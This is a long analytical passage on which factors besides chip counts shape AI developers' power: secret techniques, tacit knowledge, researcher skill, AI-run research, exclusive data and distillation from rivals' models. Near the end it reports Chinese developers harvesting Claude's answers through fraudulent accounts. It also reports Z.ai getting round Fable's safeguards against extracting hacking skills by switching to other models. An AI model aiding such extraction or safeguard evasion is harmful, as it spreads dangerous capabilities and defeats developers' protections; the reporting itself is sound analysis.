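Compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the difference between the two models because it grew 5,000-fold between their releases, which were well over a year apart. The same percentage need not hold for one leading company's advantage over another, because companies that compete at the same time use much more similar amounts of compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, so a twofold advantage in technique would have put Anthropic ahead in effective compute.

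### An odd ranking

The table converts the study's coefficients into efficiency multipliers relative to DeepSeek, first for all models and then for large models only (the half of the major developers' models with the most training compute). DeepSeek has the lowest multiplier of the ten developers, even though it is famous for getting a lot out of few chips. Microsoft, which few people would call the leader in language models, is about 27 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

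| Developer | All models | Large models only |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 27 | under 0.001 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 10 | 0.6 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |

Among large models, Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek almost disappears, and Nvidia falls from first place to last by an implausibly large margin. The second column is based on only 61 models, so its exact values are also unreliable. But if ν measured a company's general skill at using compute, it shouldn't change this much with model size.

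Microsoft and Nvidia probably rank so high because they built small models with the help of bigger ones. Microsoft largely distilled its earlier Phi models from OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia made its Minitron models by cutting parts out of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024). By that paper's figures, training the parent took almost 150 times as much compute as retraining the 4-billion-parameter version. The compute that Mertens and colleagues record for the smaller model matches the retraining alone, so much of Nvidia's apparent efficiency comes from compute that their study didn't count.

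Both companies also published these methods, so they were not secret. Mertens and colleagues define secret sauce broadly enough to include good datasets, teacher models and sound engineering, so ν is better read as everything a developer's models have in common apart from compute and date. The study's exclusion of reasoning models partly explains DeepSeek's low figure, since DeepSeek owes its reputation largely to one such model, R1.

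For the companies at the frontier, the estimates are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's multiplier relative to small developers is about 10, but its standard error is consistent with anything from 0.2 to about 550. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain. This is partly because these companies have few models in the data, and the study relies on a website's guesses for the size and training data of the large closed ones. When Mertens and colleagues drop the 16 models with guessed figures, DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model in the last period and compute is still the largest source of improvement. However, this check is weak because the contributions they print for that version add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5.

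The 809 models in the sample are also less varied than their number suggests, because 770 entries from the main source are versions of 211 base models. Two models from one developer can also differ greatly. After adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th, so judging a company's techniques by one famous model is risky. On the MATH Level 5 mathematics test, the spread is 186-fold, although compute still explains about three-quarters of performance at the frontier.

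A more basic limitation is that ν stays fixed for the whole period. If one company discovers a technique and its rivals copy it eight months later, the equation has no term for that temporary lead. The advantage ends up partly in ε, as if it belonged to one model, and partly in δ, as if everyone had always shared it. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, gave the company such a lead, but the study excludes it. Adding ten reasoning models back lowers the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor.

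### How secrets spread

The value of a secret technique depends on how long it stays secret, and people take techniques with them when they change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence from other industries that companies gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed rivals, which economists call "learning by hiring", and that restrictions on changing jobs slow this down. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has used such restrictions, requiring some senior researchers who leave to spend a year on paid leave before they can join a competitor.

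American courts may not do much to stop rivals from learning a developer's secrets by hiring its staff. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time, reasoning that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). As an example of outright theft, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets, including chip designs and software for training advanced models, to benefit China.

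Rivals can also learn a lot from a finished product, because knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. The clearest example in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80 percent on the standard competition's targets, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The academics used about half as much compute, so missing techniques may not account for the whole difference.

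After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of a very speculative figure for o1. However, the original R1 scored about 12 points below o1 on a set of reasoning tests run for *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after OpenAI released the first version of o1.

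Cloutier and colleagues find that catching up takes about half as long in each new era of AI as in the one before. In the latest era, which began in late 2025 with models that could reliably carry out long tasks, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the first leaders in five to six months. These times are a rough upper limit on how long the leaders had exclusive use of their techniques, unless followers reached the same scores another way, such as by distillation. If methods improve threefold a year, an 8.5-month lead in methods gives a multiplier of 2.2, and a 5-month lead gives 1.6. If they improve tenfold a year, the multipliers are 5.1 and 2.6.

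Leading developers may have even less of an advantage over one another, because several of them often know the same unpublished technique. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size against training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked out the rule when DeepMind published it, so keeping it secret gave the three companies an advantage over other developers but not over one another.

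Buck estimates that working inside a leading company is about as useful as knowing what a well-connected outsider will know 2.5 months later. At the same two rates of progress, a head start of 2.5 months would multiply effective compute by 1.3 to 1.6. This conversion is rough, because the estimate covers everything relevant to making AI safe and Buck considers algorithms the least important part. Still, a multiplier of 1.6 could reverse the order of OpenAI and Anthropic by effective compute, though it would barely narrow a tenfold gap between an American developer and a Chinese one.

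### Can better methods close a tenfold gap?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To compete, a developer with so much less compute would need methods that help it much more than they help its richer rivals.

A small developer could try to invent better methods faster than its larger rivals. Having little compute gives it a reason to try risky ideas that use less, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer methods it trusts. DeepSeek has produced some well-regarded inventions, such as the training method GRPO. But the developers with the most compute can run more experiments and can afford to hire many of the best researchers. OpenAI and Google came up with scaling laws, reasoning models and the Transformer-based language model. Epoch AI considers it more likely that rich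 developers innovate faster, but concedes that these inventions might not have needed much compute. The examples alone therefore can't establish that compute was the cause.

Copying a technique takes less work than inventing it, but it still takes time. Even if a follower understood a new model completely on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that even with copying, they have to do most of the research themselves. Leaders copy followers too, which is easy when a follower publishes its methods or releases its model for download. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions.

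Epoch AI also cites an economics finding that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent, but admits that this isn't directly comparable. A change in market value is very weak evidence of how many chips a borrowed idea can replace, so the evidence from developers' own spending is more useful.

Distillation is the only route that clearly favours the follower, and Epoch AI guesses that it could shrink the gap several-fold. Epoch concludes overall that better methods probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, although another breakthrough as large as reasoning might. R1 is consistent with this, even if it took a tenth of o1's training compute. DeepSeek matched a level OpenAI had already reached, and by then Cloutier and colleagues were comparing it with newer, more advanced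 models from OpenAI and Google.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these estimates depend on what developers disclose, and developers are disclosing less. In 2025, Google DeepMind began holding back some research papers for six months and requiring several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds some evidence that large AI companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

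Conference papers also suggest that companies are keeping more of their research secret, but this evidence is harder to interpret. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five major conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The share could have fallen because universities submitted more papers, even if companies kept no more secrets than before.

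Companies also reveal less about the models they sell. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's AI Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 for openness, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The index added questions and companies that year, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about, and any estimate of a developer's efficiency requires it.

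A developer can hide a lead more completely by not releasing the model at all. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in full 218 days before releasing it, and Buck writes that the company kept o1 secret for about ten months. Competition later shortened such delays. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos, about 114 days after it finished training Mythos.

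Release delays distort measurements of who is ahead. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test. If closed developers wait four months before releasing a model and open developers release theirs at once, the real lag is eight months.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, and said its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This hidden lead was modest. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the improvement as smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

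By November the gap seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who say both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof confirms that public models are a poor guide to what these companies can do, though it doesn't establish how much better the unreleased model is at other work.

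An unreleased model adds to its developer's power only if somebody uses it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore separates models that are merely unreleased from those that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or writing training data. Before competitors have seen a model of the second kind, it can help build its successor. Yet governments can't independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how companies use them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Large data centres are much harder to conceal, so when developers keep their best models to themselves, a count of chips may be better evidence of who could have a hidden lead than any ranking of public models. But it can't show which of two developers with similar numbers of chips has found the better method.

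Secrecy could also become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from the best one, so that competitors could never train on its outputs directly. A company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival, but Buck points out that this pressure weakens if AI-assisted research puts one company securely ahead. Its techniques would then stay exclusive for longer, and more of its lead would come from them rather than from chips.

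## Do researchers' skill and tacit knowledge count apart from chips?

A developer can publish a technique in full and still be better at it than anyone else, because some of the skill never gets written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a list of instructions. If tacit knowledge matters a lot in AI, two actors with the same chips and the same published papers could get very different results, and a count of chips would not show the difference.

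### Lessons from the bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 study (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) that designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that pass only from person to person. If nobody practised these skills for about two generations, they could die out, and later builders would have to reinvent the weapon even if they had the old diagrams. This contradicted the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented.

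Part of their evidence was that the Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated the work. By 1943 they understood most of the physics, and Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that the bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

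MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By then, American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but these only approximated a real explosion, and designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They used their judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't.

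The last part of their evidence was the trouble other countries had copying the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, but its project took five years.

These delays don't show how much of the difficulty was missing skill, because both countries also had to produce their own plutonium. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better example. It opened in 1952 with access to the country's fissile material and Los Alamos's documents, yet its first two bombs fizzled and it had no successful test until 1955. The example is still imperfect, because Livermore had deliberately chosen an unfamiliar design. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other weaknesses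 in their argument. Their interviewees had a reason to stress human judgement, since it was an argument against a nuclear test ban, and the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked.

An experiment at Livermore counts against the importance of tacit knowledge. The lab asked three young physicists who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons work to produce a credible design using only unclassified material. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they only had to design a bomb, and many of the problems at Los Alamos came from building one.

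Dennis takes a reasonable middle position in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. He adds that skills can become standard over time. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

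### What carries over to AI

A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the same model. The Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's diagram still had to build a bomb, whereas someone who steals or downloads a model already has the finished product. Tacit knowledge therefore does little to protect a model once it leaks or its developer releases it.

Tacit knowledge does more to protect the ability to make the next model. Like a nuclear test, the largest training run is too expensive to repeat often, so developers have to judge from smaller runs which methods will work at full size. But they can record what happens throughout a training run, while a nuclear explosion destroys instruments close to it. They can also package successful methods as software that others can use without understanding every detail. Tacit knowledge in AI probably matters most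 for the newest methods, and for a shorter time than it did in weapons design.

By 1991 Iraq's nuclear programme had bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, but it lacked skilled people and still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Iraq, despite its success in buying equipment, still needed time to learn to use it. A country with many AI chips but few people who have trained a large model could be in a similar position. Its compute share would overstate what it can develop, although it could still use its chips to run other people's models.

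### Where researchers work

Leaving skill out of the count does less harm if the best researchers tend to work where the chips are, and higher pay gives them a reason to do so. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says the gap is around twofold even after adjusting for purchasing power. It guesses that this partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Liang Wenfeng's view that China's visible gap in talent comes from its gap in compute is consistent with researchers following the chips.

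As with better algorithms, compute share would then usually still rank developers correctly but understate the gap between them. If A has 80 percent of the compute and its researchers get 1.5 times as much out of each chip as B's, A's effective share is 86 percent.

Pay is a rough guide to skill, however. American salaries are high partly because rich companies bid against one another, and DeepSeek developed well-regarded methods while paying much less.

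Meta is a useful test of whether a company that already has chips can gain the skill to use them by hiring. It hired heavily in 2025 for its Superintelligence Labs. If the new researchers made Meta's models much better relative to its compute, that would be good evidence that skill matters apart from chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the outcome still open.

### Can skill replace chips?

Skill and chips are substitutes to the extent that more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements to the extent that each is worth more when there is more of the other. If they are mainly substitutes, B can catch up with A by hiring better people. If they are mainly complements, those people will achieve more at A, and A can afford to pay them more.

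In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations, all used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 30 percent utilisation could do in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Some of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, though the tests might need many chips at once.

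Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s, or of the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. If he is right, an actor with a negligible share of the world's chips can still make an important discovery.

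The estimates are biased towards this conclusion. Barnett counted the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out many failures and much of the later work to check that an idea holds in larger models. A developer can't know in advance which experiments will succeed, so it needs compute for the failures too. He also had no data on methods that closed developers such as OpenAI keep secret, and he left out reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have found ways to use less compute.

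The computing requirements for innovations are also rising. The number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible number, and the rated speed of the hardware used for all the innovations grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. That would be a serious obstacle for many university groups, but it is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. World computing capacity has recently grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, so a typical innovation may need a shrinking share of the world's chips.

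Skill therefore seems to substitute for chips fairly well in discovering a method but poorly in exploiting it. A small team might invent a better design using a few dozen chips, but it would still need far more to train a frontier model with that design and serve it to millions of people.

### Turning chips into researchers

AI that can do research would change this relationship, because a developer could use its chips to run more researchers. Training a weapons designer took up to ten years, and each one could work on only one problem at a time. Once a developer has trained a model to be a skilled researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

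In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose research experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. In each task, the model describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it on one H100 and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, using up to 40 hours of chip time in total. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limit on chip time, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

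If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a given result and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and chip time, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including salaries. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

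A multiplier of 2.3 means getting the same result sooner on the same hardware, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, so it isn't quite equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips. A larger cluster lets a researcher run more experiments at once, but a faster researcher gets more chances to learn from one experiment before designing the next. The quality of the models' final results has also doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency.

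In these tasks, unlike in most research, the models could see a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models also lacked some of the experts' skill. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

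Extra compute may supply some of the missing judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began writing down numerical predictions and setting conditions for stopping experiments early. Its efficiency with experimental compute rose about 1.4-fold at 53 percent higher cost, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement. If the gain is real, a developer with spare inference chips can use some of them to improve its models' research skill.

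However, when Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions, they found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) included a task that did, and models recovered little of the gain from a training method that people had devised.

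It is even harder to test whether AI can choose which problems are worth working on. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its preferred answers 77 percent of the time. Models did worse, but the people who set those answers had discussed and revised their judgements, which the models couldn't do. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether human agreement had been no better than chance before the discussions, and the reply was yes. So the result is weak evidence that people have better judgement.

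If the trend in TasteVal carries over to frontier research, how well compute share measures research capacity depends on who has the best AI model for research. If A and B can both rent it, the skill of their own staff matters less, and raw compute share becomes a better measure. If only A has it, and B relies on people as good as the experts in TasteVal, counting time saved as extra chips gives A a multiplier of 2.3 and raises its effective share from 80 to about 90 percent. If only B has it, A's effective share falls to about 63 percent. An analyst would then need to know which models each developer uses internally as well as how many chips it has.

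Epoch AI's result suggests that people who can invent new methods are still a source of power separate from chips, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that they may not need many chips to do so. As long as that is true, a few researchers can shift the balance of power between developers by changing employers, even if compute shares stay the same.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an economic model of AI research to estimate how much it matters whether people are still needed. If AI directed every experiment, algorithmic progress could sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions they considered. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only in the more favourable half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

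## What does exclusive data add that compute cannot?

Developers can use compute to generate some kinds of training data, such as text written by older models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls such synthetic data arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model. But developers can't use compute to produce a record of something they never observed, such as how a hospital's patients responded to a drug. An actor that holds such records may be able to do things that a rival with more compute can't.

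### Users, experts and companies

Records of users' interactions show what people ask a model to do and where it fails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi had Claude use customers' coding sessions to reconstruct the software projects they had been working on, which gave Xiaomi realistic tasks for training its own models. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial partly to collect such sessions.

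Having many users may still not give a developer a lasting advantage. Xiaomi needed a stronger model to turn its users' sessions into good training data. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so even a leader's user records aren't fully exclusive. The OECD found that the best developers keep their places for only a few months, which should be longer if user data secured a leader's position. This evidence is indirect, because they might have lost their places even sooner without the data.

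Expert-made tasks matter most for reinforcement learning. Somebody has to write each task, build a setting where the model can attempt it and find a reliable way to score the result. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are often the hardest part of a training dataset to get, especially those that come with a carefully designed setting. More chips let a model practise more, but if the tasks are badly scored, it learns the wrong behaviour.

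However, developers can buy expert-made tasks. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes the data industry as easy to enter and not very profitable, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet Chinese demand. Models can also do some of the experts' work. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. As models get better at this, compute should replace more of the experts' labour.

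A company's internal records, such as past insurance claims, mostly make new uses possible and do less to improve a model's general capabilities. Even the best model can't tell an insurer which new claims resemble its past frauds without seeing the past claims. The insurer can show them to any model that is good enough, so these records give more bargaining power to the insurer than to AI developers. Companies can also give their records away by accident. In one case Anthropic reported, an employee of a Chinese technology company asked what seemed to be a DeepSeek model to analyse documents on the specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme, and DeepSeek passed them on to Claude.

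### Government data

Governments hold health records, satellite images and street-camera footage that private firms can't easily collect, and firms often gain access by working for the state. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether this access also helps firms develop commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

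Beraja and colleagues compared contract winners with one another, because comparing them with other firms would be misleading. The winners were older and had more capital to begin with, and a contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data. They took each firm's first contract with a public security agency, such as a police department, and classed it as data-rich if the agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. They then counted the software products each firm registered with the government, using a text classifier to separate commercial products from those meant for the state.

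| Type of software | Added within three years of a data-scarce contract | Added within three years of a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 products | 7.7 products | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 products | 8.5 products | 2.9 |

The last column shows the estimated effect of having more data. Firms produced 20 percent more commercial software and 52 percent more government software, relative to their output before the contract. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 for the commercial estimate in that column.

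The commercial gain is notable because a police contract leaves engineers less time for other customers. Beraja and colleagues attribute this gain to firms' ability to reuse data. A firm can train an algorithm on police video, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and moving data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets better. Allowing for this barely changed the result, which suggests the data itself mattered.

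The study makes a good case that the data caused the increase. Before their first contracts, the two groups' output followed similar paths. The result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for firms' funding, their earlier output, and the value of the contract. It also held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a firm's home province, where political connections might matter most.

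The study is weaker evidence about power. It counts products but doesn't measure their quality or profits, and it uses the number of nearby cameras as a proxy for how much data a firm saw. It also doesn't measure the firms' compute, so it can't show how many chips would have given the same benefit as the police video. Government data might add much less to a general-purpose language model than to facial recognition, which needs huge numbers of faces. The safest conclusion is that a state can help its firms in particular markets by choosing who sees its data, and that a count of chips would not include this advantage.

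### Data from a rival's model

A developer without good training data of its own can get some through distillation, by collecting answers from a rival's model. Those answers contain some of what the rival learned with its own chips, experts and users. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute and points out that buying access to a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

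Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold efficiency gain on three pieces of evidence, which it calls patchy. The first comes from DeepSeek, which used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The smaller models then needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on the MATH test. The dataset had only about 4 billion tokens.

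The second case is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The third is OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The savings in the three cases are in compute, data and model size, so they can't be combined into one multiplier.

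The DeepSeek results also show that some abilities are much easier to pass on than others. R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond. A distilled model can therefore score close to its teacher on a well-chosen benchmark and far below it on others. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

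Reinforcement learning limits what a follower can gain from distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Distillation can give the model a good start, but the follower still needs chips for the reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

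### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In September, Anthropic published higher counts and accused more companies. The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company.

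| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | accused, but no count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

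Interconnects estimated that the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But the September count for DeepSeek is 80 times higher, which would be 120 to 300 billion tokens at the same length per exchange. Some of this may not have been training data, since Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'.

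The US government made similar accusations. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and officials claimed that its Kimi K3 model was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5. In September, the FBI and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

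China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as a common and neutral practice (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). It had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). The American developer Thinking Machines, for example, openly used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model (Sequoia Capital, *America’s Open-Model Paradox*). But Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

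The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 is the weakest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3, and Lambert thinks Fable came too late to have had much effect. A Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases, which understates the gap. Anthropic itself reported in September that Moonshot mostly used Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models.

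The broader claim that Chinese developers collected a lot of data from American models is more convincing. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and outsiders can't check their logs, but OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other, and Anthropic's account is detailed. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much the data helped. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites an analyst who credits Chinese developers with a much more efficient way for models to process long texts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives models a good start in learning to reason, but doesn't consider it the main source of Chinese progress.

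### Dependence on the leader

Suppose A has 80 chips and B has 20, but distillation makes each of B's chips four times as useful for matching a model that A has released. B can then match that model as if it also had 80 chips, and an analyst who compared only released models might judge A and B equally strong. If A denies B access to its next model, B keeps what it has learned but must make further progress with only its 20 chips. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, B will eventually fall about six months behind. Compute share would therefore be a better guide than a ranking of models to what B can do alone, although the ranking would better describe the present.

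This dependence gives A power only if A can cut B off. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. According to Ruberry, Anthropic later warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, even though Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. A single leader's refusal may therefore achieve little while other strong models are available.

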